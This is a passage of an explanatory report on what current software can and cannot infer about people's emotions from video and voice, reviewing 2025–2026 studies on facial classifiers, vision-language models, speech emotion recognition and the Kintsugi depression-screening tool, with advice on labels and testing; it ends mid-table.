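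Agreement on valence was much better when speakers talked about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model score each passage from 1 to 5 for personal significance. In the most significant passages, the CCC for valence reached about 0.6 to 0.8, while in the natural monologues it was near 0 at the two lowest levels. The speakers did not rate significance themselves, and the researchers checked only a random 10% of the scores for obvious errors. The 0.8 came from the same language model that had scored the passages for significance.

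This result is encouraging for valence, because callers to a crisis line usually talk about things that matter to them. But a counsellor who has heard a woman describe losing her room already knows that she feels bad. It would be more useful to know whether she is agitated beneath a calm voice, which is a matter of activation, and the models could not predict activation. The software also did well on personally significant statements, and a caller who says little beyond "I'm fine" makes few of them.

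*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) found a similar gap with video. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash videos of people working with a robot and had it describe their emotions. They converted its descriptions and the human ones into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then computed the cosine similarity between them, where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. The model's descriptions had an average similarity of 0.860 to observers' descriptions and 0.693 to people's descriptions of their own feelings.

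The two figures come from different studies. The observers watched 36 clips of people doing a craft project, while the self-reports came from 40 other people who filled candy bags alongside a different robot that was sometimes made to fail. Some of the gap may reflect the task or the participants, although Hong and colleagues think it more likely that the model has trouble inferring what people feel. The figure of 0.693 also does not mean that the model was right 69% of the time, since an older system in the first study averaged 0.771 with outputs such as "neutral person, scissors, chair".

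The robot also used the model's descriptions to adapt its apologies after a failed delivery, and 31 of the 40 participants preferred the adapted apologies to a fixed one. The descriptions did not match those 31 participants' feelings significantly better than the other nine's. A service therefore shouldn't take users' satisfaction as evidence that a system has understood them.

### A procedure for choosing labels

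1. Start with the decision and write down what result would change it. If the counsellor only needs a prompt to ask again, a description of the voice may be enough, and the software doesn't need to infer a feeling. If the result could send an ambulance, the target has to concern what the caller will do.

2. Match the label to the target. For a displayed expression, use trained coders, who can agree closely. Barrett and colleagues report that experts approach an agreement of 0.80 on individual facial movements. For a felt state, use self-reports from as close to the moment as possible, and for future behavior, use follow-up records. Where only observer labels are affordable, collect self-reports for a sample of the same recordings and publish the agreement between the two.

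3. When annotators disagree, find out why before combining their answers. If some heard a tremor and others didn't, clearer instructions or better audio may help. If they all heard it but disagreed about what it meant, the recording probably doesn't settle the question, and adding annotators won't change that. Keep every rating, because an average can hide the problem. Two listeners who hear despair and two who hear calm should not turn into a label of "moderate distress". The model can learn to predict the split instead, and the service can refer calls with a wide split to a person.

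4. Fix the rule for breaking ties in advance, and don't let it depend on the signal that the software will analyze. Le Mau and colleagues gave each scenario the emotion with the highest median rating, then used the smallest spread of ratings to break ties. For any ties that remained, they chose the emotion whose predicted expression best matched the actor's face. This was tolerable in their study, because it could only favor the theory that they ended up doubting. In a product test, a similar rule would make the software look more accurate than it is. Contested recordings should also stay in the test set, since a live service can't exclude difficult callers as Su and colleagues did.

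5. Check whether people can and will report what they feel. Some have alexithymia, a difficulty in putting emotions into words, and others have a reason to hide the truth, such as a caller who fears that the police will come. It can help to ask in private, to have someone with no power over the outcome do the asking, and to ask more than once in different ways. Clinical interviews and later events can provide further evidence. Observer labels can't simply replace a doubtful self-report, because observers may be misled by the same composure. If the sources still conflict, the service has no right answer to train on. It should limit the software to describing the displayed expression. Where the question is whether someone is lying, that person's own account can't be the standard, and the developer needs independent evidence of the facts.

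6. Test the system on the people and situations it will meet, and report the results for each group separately. Lee and colleagues describe people with Möbius syndrome, a congenital paralysis of the face, who have emotions but can't show them facially. They also discuss display rules, the learned norms about which emotions a person may show and when. An overall average can conceal complete failure for a small group.

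7. Name the output after its label. If the training data came from listeners, the screen should say "most listeners would say she sounds distressed". The counsellor then knows that nobody has yet asked the caller, and can do so.

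## What video of faces and bodies can support

A therapist or mediator working by video can see a client's face, gaze and posture, and software can analyze the same images. Most tests of such software compare its answers with observers' judgments or with the expression someone was trying to pose, so a good score doesn't show that the software can tell what a client feels.

### Two ways to turn video into a judgment

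A specialized classifier finds the face in a frame, crops the picture around it and passes the crop through a neural network. Most of the network turns the pixels into numbers that describe the face, called features. A small final layer, the head, converts the features into a score for each label in a fixed set. Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, tested five such classifiers on pictures of children, using the labels neutral, happy, sad, surprise, fear, disgust, anger and contempt. Some classifiers also score single muscle movements, such as a dropped jaw, or place the face on scales of valence and activation. For video, the researchers had each classifier label separate frames and took the most common label, which discards the order of the movements.

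A vision-language model is a general model that accepts pictures as well as text. A developer picks frames from the video, perhaps one per second or 32 per clip, adds a question and gets a written answer. A classifier receives only the cropped face, but a vision-language model can take the room, the objects and the other people into account. It also isn't limited to a fixed list of answers, so it may answer questions that no picture can settle. An operator who asks whether a woman is honest may get as fluent a reply as if they had asked whether she is smiling.

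### What current systems do well

Vision-language models are good at describing a scene. For *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) collected 1,208 clips, each about 12 seconds long, of young children with caregivers or other children. Annotators watched the clips without sound and recorded what they saw, and the researchers turned these notes into multiple-choice questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people, the open-weight model with the best overall score, and a small OpenAI model.

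| Question about the clip | People | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the scene takes place | 90.6 | 94.9 | 80.4 |
| The main activity | 67.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 |
| Attention to an object | 88.7 | 91.7 | 84.0 |
| Attention that two people share | 93.2 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
| What happens at a given moment | 95.3 | 67.3 | 63.0 |
| What caused a reaction | 86.1 | 76.7 | 70.5 |
| What an action led to | 94.0 | 58.3 | 59.6 |

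Qwen3.5-27B did better than people at identifying the setting and the main activity, but about 30 points worse at judging whether two people were attending to the same thing. A mediator rarely needs software to identify the setting. Software that noticed one party looking away whenever the other mentioned the house would be more useful, but the models were weakest on this kind of cue. The clips show children, so results for adults may differ. The two commercial models tested, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, are small, and their makers' larger models may do better.

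On videos that include adults, the best model was nearly as accurate as people. *SOCIAL CAPTION* (Mathur, Thumu and colleagues, 2026) used 943 four-choice questions about 145 one-minute videos, such as why an audience was laughing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79% correctly from the pictures alone and 82% when it also had a transcript. The comparison figure for ordinary people is about 85%.

In the same test, a small language model given only the transcript answered 65% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, so a model can score well without using the video. One video model, LongVA, did not do significantly better with both the video and the transcript. Gemini's 79% without a transcript is stronger evidence that it used the video, although the wording of the questions may have helped. Tests of products that receive both words and video should include a run without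 the video. Otherwise, a system that answers "sad" because the transcript contains "I've lost my home" will appear to read faces.

Specialized classifiers do best on posed expressions, especially smiles. Four of the five classifiers in the audit by Hallmen and colleagues correctly labeled between 89% and 96% of posed studio portraits of children. *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor* (Yoshihara, Amano and Takahashi, 2026) tested a commercial product on 40 healthy Japanese adults aged 18 to 30. The participants held a positive, a neutral and a negative expression for 30 seconds each while the product classified every frame. Agreement, measured by kappa (κ), where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for telling positive faces from neutral ones.

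The score for telling negative faces from neutral ones was 0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero. On an even mix of the two, that means being right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A therapist mostly needs to notice the negative expressions, so the product is weakest where an error would matter most. Users might not notice this weakness, since 85% of the participants agreed that the software's result for the negative expression matched what they had meant to show.

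### A test of 2,500 generated portraits

Software may also read faces better than a test suggests. EmoNet-Face-HQ is a set of 2,500 portraits made by image generators. Four psychology experts rated every portrait on 40 emotion categories, from 0 (absent) to 7 (most intense). The researchers who built the set concluded that vision-language models did not, on average, reliably beat random guessing, and that the task needed a model trained for it. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) kept the portraits and ratings but changed how they asked the models the question and how they read the answers.

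The original test had each model write out its ratings, and one of its two prompts required exactly 25 emotions per face. A model that detected three emotions had to list 22 more, and each of those counted against it. In the original results, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the experts no better than chance when given that prompt. With the other prompt, which set no number, it named about five emotions per face and agreed with the experts nearly as much as they agreed with each other.

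The measure of agreement was a weighted version of kappa:

κ_w = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² O_ij] / [Σ (i − j)² E_ij]

O_ij is the share of portraits that one rater scores i and the other scores j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. Because the formula squares the difference between two ratings, a 7 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 5 against a 4. Agreement between two experts averaged only 0.202 across all 40 categories, so the researchers concentrated on the five where the experts were most consistent: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude.

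They ran eleven open-weight models with between 1.3 and 14 billion parameters. Instead of requesting a list, they asked 40 separate questions of the form "Does this face express anger?" and ignored the written reply. They read the probabilities that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, and computed "yes" as a share of the two. To get from this number, p, to the experts' scale, they used ranks:

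rating = Q(F(p))

F(p) is the share of portraits whose "yes" probability is no higher than p, and Q gives the expert rating at that rank. The researchers worked out the conversion on half the portraits and applied it to the other half, so a portrait's own ratings could not influence its score.

In one example, Google's Gemma-4-12B named ten emotions in a written reply about a portrait but left out elation, which three of the four experts had seen. Its "yes" probability for elation was only 1.1%, but that was higher than for 84% of the portraits, so the probability held information that the written reply lacked. The low figure also shows that these numbers are not calibrated probabilities, and a screen that displayed them as such would mislead the person reading it.

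| Agreement on the five categories | κ_w |
|---|---|
| Eleven models, written ratings (average) | 0.425 |
| One expert with another | 0.468 |
| Eleven models, "yes" probabilities (average) | 0.553 |
| The model trained for the task (its better version here) | 0.555 |
| The average of three experts with the fourth | 0.563 |

With the new method, all eleven models agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did. Two changes contributed about equally. Asking about one emotion at a time raised the score by 0.059 in a test on 500 portraits, and reading the model's probabilities instead of its printed answer added 0.048.

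"Above expert agreement" is a modest claim, however. The experts often disagreed. For one portrait, one expert rated relief 7 while two rated it 0. Only one of the eleven models significantly beat the average of three experts. For anger, which matters most to a mediator or a police officer, the models' average fell slightly below the experts' agreement. The result also depends on converting ranks to ratings, since only two models were significantly above the experts without that step. Before using the method, a service would therefore need experts to rate a sample of its own clients' faces.

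The study is also weak evidence about real people. A generated portrait doesn't show a real person, so there is no feeling for the experts or the model to identify correctly. Each picture is a still image of a single cropped face, with no indication of what led to the expression. When Hallmen and colleagues tried the method on 2,052 photographs of 171 real people posing six expressions, accuracy rose by only three points on average, and two models did worse. With the neutral faces removed, average accuracy fell slightly.

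The study still gives a good reason to distrust low scores on tests based on a model's written answers, because some of the errors may come from how the researchers asked the questions.

### Where performance drops

Facial emotion classifiers lose much of their accuracy when tested on pictures from a new source. Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026), in *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, trained three leading classifiers on each of three large photograph collections, AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW, and tested every version on all three. The strongest classifier, POSTER++, got 92% of the faces right when trained and tested on RAF-DB, but the same version got 49% right on AffectNet and 52% on ExpW. Another classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 37%.

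Some of this loss comes from the labels. Different annotators worked on each collection and may have had different ideas of what counts as fear or sadness, so a classifier trained on one group's labels will look wrong to another. A service that buys the classifier may have the same problem, because its staff are another group judging the faces. Accuracy also makes these systems look better than they are, because happy and neutral faces outnumber all others in the collections. When trained and tested on ExpW, POSTER++ was 73% accurate, but its F1 score was 0.50. F1 combines the share of an emotion's faces that the classifier finds with the share of its labels for that emotion that are correct. The researchers averaged F1 across emotions, so rare ones such as fear, disgust and anger counted as much as common ones.

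Spontaneous video is harder still. On one set of clips of children reacting to things they watched or experienced, the five classifiers that Hallmen and colleagues audited were right 30% to 42% of the time, while answering "happy" every time would have been right 34% of the time. On a second set, the classifiers did barely better than chance. This is partly because speech moves the face more than most feelings do. When the researchers tried to pick out the frame with the strongest expression, they tended to get one in which the child was speaking or moving.

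Even in still pictures, the classifiers were less accurate when the mouth was open. Accuracy was 46% on open-mouthed faces and 69% on closed-mouthed ones, and a gap of 10 to 21 points remained after the researchers accounted for the different mix of expressions in each group. The classifiers labeled frightened faces as surprised more often than as frightened, and this error was associated with a dropped jaw. In therapy, mediation or a job interview, people spend most of their time on camera talking, so their mouths are often open.

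Body language is also hard to read because many movements mean nothing. *Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called Motion2Mind, built from four-second clips of films, sitcoms and reality shows. Annotators matched each movement to a meaning from a published dictionary of body language, or marked it as having no particular meaning. The models saw the clip and up to a minute of dialogue, then chose the best explanation from four. The table shows the percentage they got right.

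| | Movements with a meaning | Movements without one |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 76.3 | 86.3 |
| Graduate students in other fields | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 64.9 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 65.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 | 0.0 |

The larger models did as well as the students when a movement had a meaning, but worse when the right answer was that it had none. In one clip, a person was just sitting forward, and o1 interpreted this as an intention to show empathy. Such a misreading could do damage in a custody mediation, because it comes with a plausible explanation and nobody in the room has a reason to check it.

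Motion2Mind takes its answers from a single dictionary, so a model could lose points for a sensible interpretation that the dictionary lacks. The form of the question affected scores here too. When asked whether a particular movement appeared in a clip, o1 was right 45% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. But it was right 64% of the time when it had to pick the movement from several options, which ought to be harder, so some of its failure to detect movements may reflect the yes-or-no format. GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, so their scores are a baseline for later models and don't measure what software can do now.

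*Chehre* (Azari, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, found the opposite error, with models missing expressions that most people saw. In the study, 203 students filmed themselves acting out 40 emojis, and the researchers transferred the movements onto synthetic faces to protect the students' privacy. About 30 observers then rated each of 2,111 videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the label that observers had rated highest in 43.5% of videos, and GPT-5.6-Terra, with its reasoning turned off, did so in 42.7%. GPT-5.6-Terra also put "none" among its top two answers in 18% of videos where most observers had seen an expression. The open-weight models did this in 29% to 60%. Because some systems report too many expressions and others too few, a service can't correct for both faults with one rule, such as treating every reported expression as doubtful.

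The observers in *Chehre* often disagreed with each other. Their agreement score was 0.305 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, even though nearly all of them were students of about the same age at a North American university. GPT-5.6-Terra chose the observers' most common label for 59% of the 300 videos they agreed on most, but for only 33% of the 300 they agreed on least.

Azari and colleagues also tested whether a model could reproduce the disagreement among observers. On the most divisive videos, a single set of ratings from GPT-5.6-Terra resembled those of 28% of observers. The figure rose to 56% when the researchers ran the model 25 times, each time telling it to answer as a different sort of observer, such as a very friendly and submissive one. Varying the instructions this way could help a service refer divisive cases to a person. But the model's answers still didn't resemble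 the ratings of almost half the observers, so agreement among the 25 answers doesn't show that people would agree.

None of these tests included the strongest models available in late 2026, and a gap between software and people can close quickly. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested how well models and people tell generated faces from real ones. Fourteen models collected in June 2026 did not beat the average young adult, but two of the five added about four weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, did. Spotting a fake portrait is a different skill from reading an emotion, so this result is little evidence of how newer models would do on *Chehre*, but it is a good reason to rerun such tests before buying. A better model would not remove problems outside the model, such as observers who disagree or feelings that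 don't show on the face.

### Light, camera angle, short clips and missing context

Bad lighting, turned heads, partly covered faces, blur and low resolution hide the parts of the face that a classifier needs, according to the review *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026). Vendors' tests often avoid these conditions. Even the independent study of Kokoro Sensor recorded people in far more controlled conditions than a client's video call on a phone in a parked car. Participants sat in a quiet laboratory with a good camera on top of the computer, and the researcher corrected their posture and face position before recording.

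Accuracy drops slightly when a person looks away from the camera. In the audit of children's faces, the drop was six points. People on a video call usually look at the other person's image rather than at the lens, and in a mediation they look at each other.

Software can miss brief expressions and actions. Mathur and colleagues gave the models one frame per second, so an expression that lasted half a second could fall between two frames. Huynh and colleagues found that models tended to miss brief actions even within a 12-second clip. A buyer should ask how many frames per second the system analyzes, since a product that works from a few stills cannot support claims about fleeting expressions. A longer recording doesn't solve this if the software analyzes fewer frames per second.

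Adding a transcript improved every model in the *SOCIAL CAPTION* tests, by up to 12 points, though the two Gemini models gained only one to three. But a model that combines the face with the words no longer provides independent evidence about the face. If a client says he is furious and the software then reports anger, the counsellor has learned nothing new and may wrongly take the report as confirmation from the video.

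### Which people the software reads worse

Measured error rates for particular groups are scarce, and some of the best come from tests on pictures of children. In the audit by Hallmen and colleagues, the five classifiers were right on average for 61% of pictures of White children, 60% for Black children and 53% for South Asian children. The sample included only ten South Asian children, and the researchers treat that gap as exploratory. They suspect the training pictures contained too few South Asian faces. They also argue that skin color does not explain the errors, because the results for Black and White children were nearly identical. That is somewhat reassuring, but they relied on the collection's race labels without measuring skin tone, and they tested only specialized classifiers.

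Vision-language models have their own biases. *Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them for bias by gender, race, age and skin tone, and the least biased scored 98 on a scale where 0 is ideal. This general measure doesn't show how often the models misread an emotion in any group. The researchers also concluded that a bias test needs several wordings of each question. A service that checks its system with one prompt could miss a bias that another would reveal.

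In the audit, the same five classifiers were right for 49% to 64% of the faces in the largest collection of children's pictures and for 44% to 68% of those in a standard adult collection. The pictures differ in too many other ways to establish whether classifiers read children worse than adults. The audit does show that developers can repair some of the errors. The researchers retrained only the head of each network on pictures of a few dozen children and gained 13 to 28 points on the two largest collections. The improvement did not carry over from one collection to another, so a service would need labeled pictures of people like its own clients.

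Training data from many countries is no substitute for testing a product on local clients, though a vendor may offer the size and variety of its data as an answer to cultural differences. Kokoro Sensor's documentation lists more than 14 million videos from 90 countries, yet the product could hardly tell young Japanese adults' negative expressions from neutral ones. Yoshihara and colleagues mention research in which people in Eastern countries suppressed facial movement more than people in Western ones. That might explain the result, but they tested no other group for comparison.

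None of the tests in this section gives an error rate for people with facial paralysis or for autistic people. The Kokoro Sensor study excluded anyone with a neuromuscular disorder of the face or a diagnosed psychiatric disorder, so its results do not cover many of the patients a hospital would use Kokoro Sensor on. A classifier that relies on movement will tend to label a face that can't move as neutral, whatever the person feels. Comparing people with their own earlier behavior, as REsCUE does, can't reveal feelings that the face never shows. Until a developer has measured the errors for these groups, a service should leave face analysis off for them, and should not make them disclose a diagnosis to have it turned off.

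The table sets out what this evidence supports at each step from the recording to the decision.

| Link in the chain | Video supports it well | Video supports it weakly | Video does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded signal | The setting, the main activity and the objects in view | Brief movements, and whether two people attend to the same thing | Anything off camera or between the sampled frames |
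| Displayed expression | A clear smile against a neutral face | Negative expressions, faces that are talking, and the label most observers would choose | A single correct label where observers disagree |
| Felt state | Nothing in these tests | A guess that someone feels good or bad, for that person to confirm | A feeling that the person hides or cannot show |
| Intention or character | Nothing in these tests | A likely reason for a reaction, when the words and the situation are also known | Honesty, dangerousness or fitness for a job |
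| Decision | Nothing in these tests | A prompt to look again or ask a question | The choice of what to do about the person |

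## What a voice can support

Software can use the sound of a crisis-line caller's voice to make three kinds of claim. It can describe the voice, for example by noting a tremble and a four-second pause before "I'm fine." It can name an emotion, such as fear. It can also estimate whether she has a lasting condition such as depression, which she would still have while laughing. Doing one of these tasks well is little evidence that the software can do another well.

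### From sound to score

Besides the words, a recording contains the speaker's pitch, loudness, speaking rate, pauses and voice quality, such as how breathy or rough the voice sounds. Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, took 375 measurements from each recording: 325 described how the sound's energy was spread across frequencies, 34 covered pitch and voice quality, and 16 covered timing. A counsellor can hear a long pause, but can't check by ear whether the energy in one of 26 frequency bands is unusual.

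*Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, a review, links depression to less variation in pitch, less vocal energy, slower speech and longer pauses, but tired people can sound like that too.

Newer systems use a speech encoder instead of a list of measurements. This neural network has learned from many hours of recordings to turn short stretches of sound into numbers. A developer can then train a small second network to turn those numbers into a score. An audio language model instead passes the numbers to a language model, which can answer a written question such as "How does she sound?"

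Describing the voice is the safest of the three tasks, because someone else can check the description against the recording. Software can time a pause precisely. Loudness is less dependable because it changes when the caller moves the phone, and "trembling" depends on a listener's judgment. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) lists reliable measurement in real-world settings among the conditions for clinical use. The hotline study by Chiba and colleagues gives only suggestive evidence that such descriptions improve a system's judgments.

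### Naming an emotion from a short clip

Much of the recent research on emotion in speech uses MSP-Podcast, a collection of clips from podcasts. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) describes a version with more than 237 hours of speech from over 1,500 people. Annotators choose an emotion for each clip and rate it on seven-point scales, including activation and valence. Each clip is then labeled with the most common emotion chosen and the average rating on each scale.

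Researchers competed on this collection in a 2025 challenge. At least five annotators had labeled each clip, and the organizers excluded from the test any clip the annotators could not agree on, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025). *MATER* (2025) reports that the test had 3,200 clips, spread evenly over eight emotions. This was a fair way to compare systems, but a crisis line can't exclude ambiguous voices, and its callers will sound neutral more often than contemptuous.

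Some researchers preserve annotators' disagreement in the training labels. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) converts the annotators' choices into a probability for each emotion and trains the model to predict those probabilities. These labels still record what listeners thought, and El-Tawil and colleagues found that this can differ widely from what speakers say they feel.

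### When tone and words disagree

When someone says "I'm fine" in a despairing voice, a system's reading depends on how much weight it gives the voice. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with several kinds of clips. In some, actors said neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in emotional tones. In others, the words and tone agreed, or conflicted, as in sarcastic lines from television shows. The rest contained only sounds such as laughs and sighs. The models chose from a list of five to ten emotions.

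The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models received the recording without a transcript. The last column shows what a system would score by always choosing the most common label.

| Type of clip | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best model | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional tone | 34.9 | 34.9 | 16.9 |
| Words and tone agree | 37.6 | 42.4 | 26.5 |
| Words and tone conflict | 36.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
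| No words | 15.7 | 22.7 | 32.6 |

On the sarcastic clips, no model did better than a system that ignored the recording and gave the same answer every time. That doesn't mean the models detected nothing. Chen and colleagues also calculated how often each model would be right if it kept giving its usual mix of answers but assigned them to clips at random:

expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion *i*, and qᵢ is the share of clips for which *i* is correct. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the sarcastic clips, this came to 22.5%, well below its actual 36.9%. The models often detected that the words and tone didn't match, but they labeled most such clips as ridicule or frustration, whether the speaker was angry, disgusted or sad.

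The neutral sentences are closer to "I'm fine," and the models tended to label them "neutral" even when the voice was clearly emotional. Adding a transcript to the recording lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy from 34.0% to 19.8%, although the transcript contained no information about the emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 41.7%. A counsellor who sees "neutral" on the screen could be reassured when the software may have done little more than read the words.

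The clips averaged 3.5 seconds and came without the rest of the conversation. The researchers compared the models with guessing, not with people. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the actors were trying to convey an emotion, and a caller who is trying to hide one should be harder to read.

*When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) proposes processing words and tone separately before combining them. In its example, an angry speaker says, "Well done—now we're both trapped." A system based on Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, labels this as happiness because of "well done." Other encoders detect the anger but give an ambiguous answer because they mix the pronunciation of the words with the tone. The example comes from researchers promoting their own method, so it is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as evidence that the method works.

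A crisis line could use a simpler version of the idea by scoring the transcript and the voice separately and alerting the counsellor when the scores diverge. The counsellor could then ask the caller, so the software would not have to determine which score was right.

### The Kintsugi depression test

Screening for depression is a different task because the label describes a person's state over weeks rather than seconds. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) tested software from the Californian company Kintsugi that analyzes how people sound, not what they say. They proposed it as an aid for family doctors but did not test it in their practices. Instead, they recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and asked them to answer "How was your day?" on their own devices for at least 25 seconds.

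Participants also completed the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The researchers counted 10 or more as moderate to severe depression. Of the 14,898 people in the analysis, 10,442 provided training data and the other 4,456 formed the test set. The software gave each voice a score between 0 and 1. It reported signs of depression as detected above 0.5631 and not detected below 0.4449, and recommended further evaluation for scores in between.

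Sensitivity was 71.3% and specificity 73.5%, but both figures leave out the 920 people, about 21% of the test set, whose scores fell in the middle. Counting everyone, the software was right for fewer than six people in ten, wrong for about two, and gave no answer for the other two. Referring uncertain cases to a clinician is sensible, but leaving these hardest cases out of the calculation makes the published accuracy look better than a clinic would find it. The researchers had also excluded 6,574 people, nearly a third of those who had met the other criteria, because their audio was unusable. A clinic would have to screen such patients some other way.

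The software's accuracy varied by sex and age. Sensitivity was 74.0% for women and 59.3% for men, while specificity was 68.9% for women and 83.9% for men. This pattern would be expected if the software tended to give men lower scores whether or not they were depressed. Mazur and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to associate masculine voices with a lower chance of depression, which is less common among men. Men also made up only 27% of the training data. The pattern was the same for people aged 60 or over, with a sensitivity of 63.4% and a specificity of 86.8%.

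All these figures measure agreement with a questionnaire, not with a clinician's diagnosis. Three of the five researchers worked for Kintsugi and owned shares in it. Just over 45% of participants had high PHQ-9 scores, far above the rate of depression in the general population, so a positive result would be less likely to be correct in ordinary screening.

### What happened to the product

Kintsugi sought clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through its De Novo pathway, which is for new kinds of low-risk medical device. In the slides *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, Chang, the company's founder, lists a meeting with the agency in each year from 2022 to 2025. Chang also describes a study that compared the software with a structured interview by a clinician, a better standard than a questionnaire. The slides don't report the software's sensitivity or specificity in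 that study. Chang argues that software that gave no answer for 35% of patients would still be a big improvement, because fewer than 4% of primary care visits include screening.

Kintsugi ran out of money before it could get FDA clearance for its tool. Hart's report for The Verge, *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (2026), attributes part of the delay to government shutdowns. The slides refer to a "De Novo submission," but *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, says that Kintsugi never filed one. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang announced that the company was ending its commercial operations and releasing its core work for anyone to use.

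A later version of the software is therefore freely available. Its documentation, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, says the developers adapted it from Whisper using about 863 hours of speech from about 35,000 people. The documentation limits the model's use to recordings of one person speaking English and warns that noise may reduce accuracy. Chang's slides had called the commercial product "language-agnostic" and "invisible to the patient." A service that adopts the free version would have to remove the counsellor's voice from recordings first, and should tell callers that the software is in use.

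Hart raised the possibility that employers or insurers will use the model without the safeguards of health care. Chang replied that underuse was the more realistic risk. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open-source releases often lack the detailed records that regulators expect, so a company that builds on the model may have to repeat much of the validation.

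### Tests by other researchers

Wiley and colleagues, none of whom lists Kintsugi as an employer, ran the released model unchanged on three collections of recordings. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

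In two collections of English-language interviews, the AUC was about 0.71. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, that corresponds to sensitivity and specificity of about 65% each. Both figures are lower than in the company's study, which left uncertain cases out of the calculation. One collection extends the other, so the two results do not independently confirm each other.

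The third collection of recordings came from women about 22 weeks pregnant, who completed two questionnaires. The model's AUC was 0.510, about chance, when the correct answers came from the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicide. The AUC was 0.645 for the same women and recordings when the correct answers came from a modified version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale instead.

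Wiley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to distress rather than to the physical symptoms that the PHQ-8 also counts. Pregnancy can cause such symptoms in someone who isn't depressed. The model's scores were weakly correlated with crying (0.26), sadness (0.21) and feeling overwhelmed (0.20), though only the correlation with crying remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers had not planned the comparison between questionnaires, and they had changed the Edinburgh scale's answer options, so its usual cut-offs may not apply. They also excluded anyone with current suicidal thoughts, so the study is a poor guide to crisis callers.

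Published accuracy figures can depend heavily on which result researchers choose to report. *Performance of Automatic Speech Analysis in Detecting Depression* (Maran, Braquehais and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 105 studies. Many had tried several methods, so the reviewers recorded the highest and lowest results from each. The highest results averaged 84% sensitivity and 83% specificity, while the lowest averaged 63% and 60%. A vendor that cites only the higher pair is reporting the best of many attempts. The reviewers concluded that the technology was not ready to be used alone.

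Software that analyses words as well as voice may do better. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested such a model on calls between patients and health-care case managers. The researchers removed the part of each call in which the patient answered the depression questionnaire, and the AUC was still between 0.79 and 0.83, depending on the severity cut-off. Some of them worked for the vendor, Ellipsis Health. The result doesn't show how much the voice contributed, because patients may have talked about their symptoms elsewhere in the call.

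### How a test can reward the wrong thing

Suppose a researcher records 100 people, half of them depressed, and cuts each recording into ten clips. She shuffles the 1,000 clips, trains software on 800 and tests it on the other 200. Nearly everyone in the test also appears in the training data. Software that had only learned to recognize the speakers and which of them were depressed could score close to 100%, yet do no better than chance on a new speaker.

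Some published studies mistakenly put the same people in the training and test data. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, cite a review of 66 studies, at least six of which made this mistake. Another 16 did not describe their methods well enough for the reviewers to tell. Dividing the data by person before cutting up the recordings prevents the problem.

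Small test sets can make results unreliable even when no speaker appears in both the training and test data. Ishikawa and Duke compared 96 models on E-DAIC, the larger of the interview collections that Wiley and colleagues used, whose official test has only 56 participants. The model that ranked first on the rest of the data ranked 20th on the official test, and the official winner ranked 41st on the rest. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the 56 participants, the winner stayed in first place only 32.3% of the time. They also tested two published systems, one in Chinese and one in Italian, that had scored about 0.95 out of 1 on their own collections. Both did much worse on recordings from elsewhere.

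Other differences between speakers and recordings can distort a score in the ways shown below.

| What differs | What the software may pick up | Effect on the reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Accent or language | Speech patterns of one group, such as the pitch changes that distinguish words in Mandarin | A test within that group overstates accuracy for everyone else |
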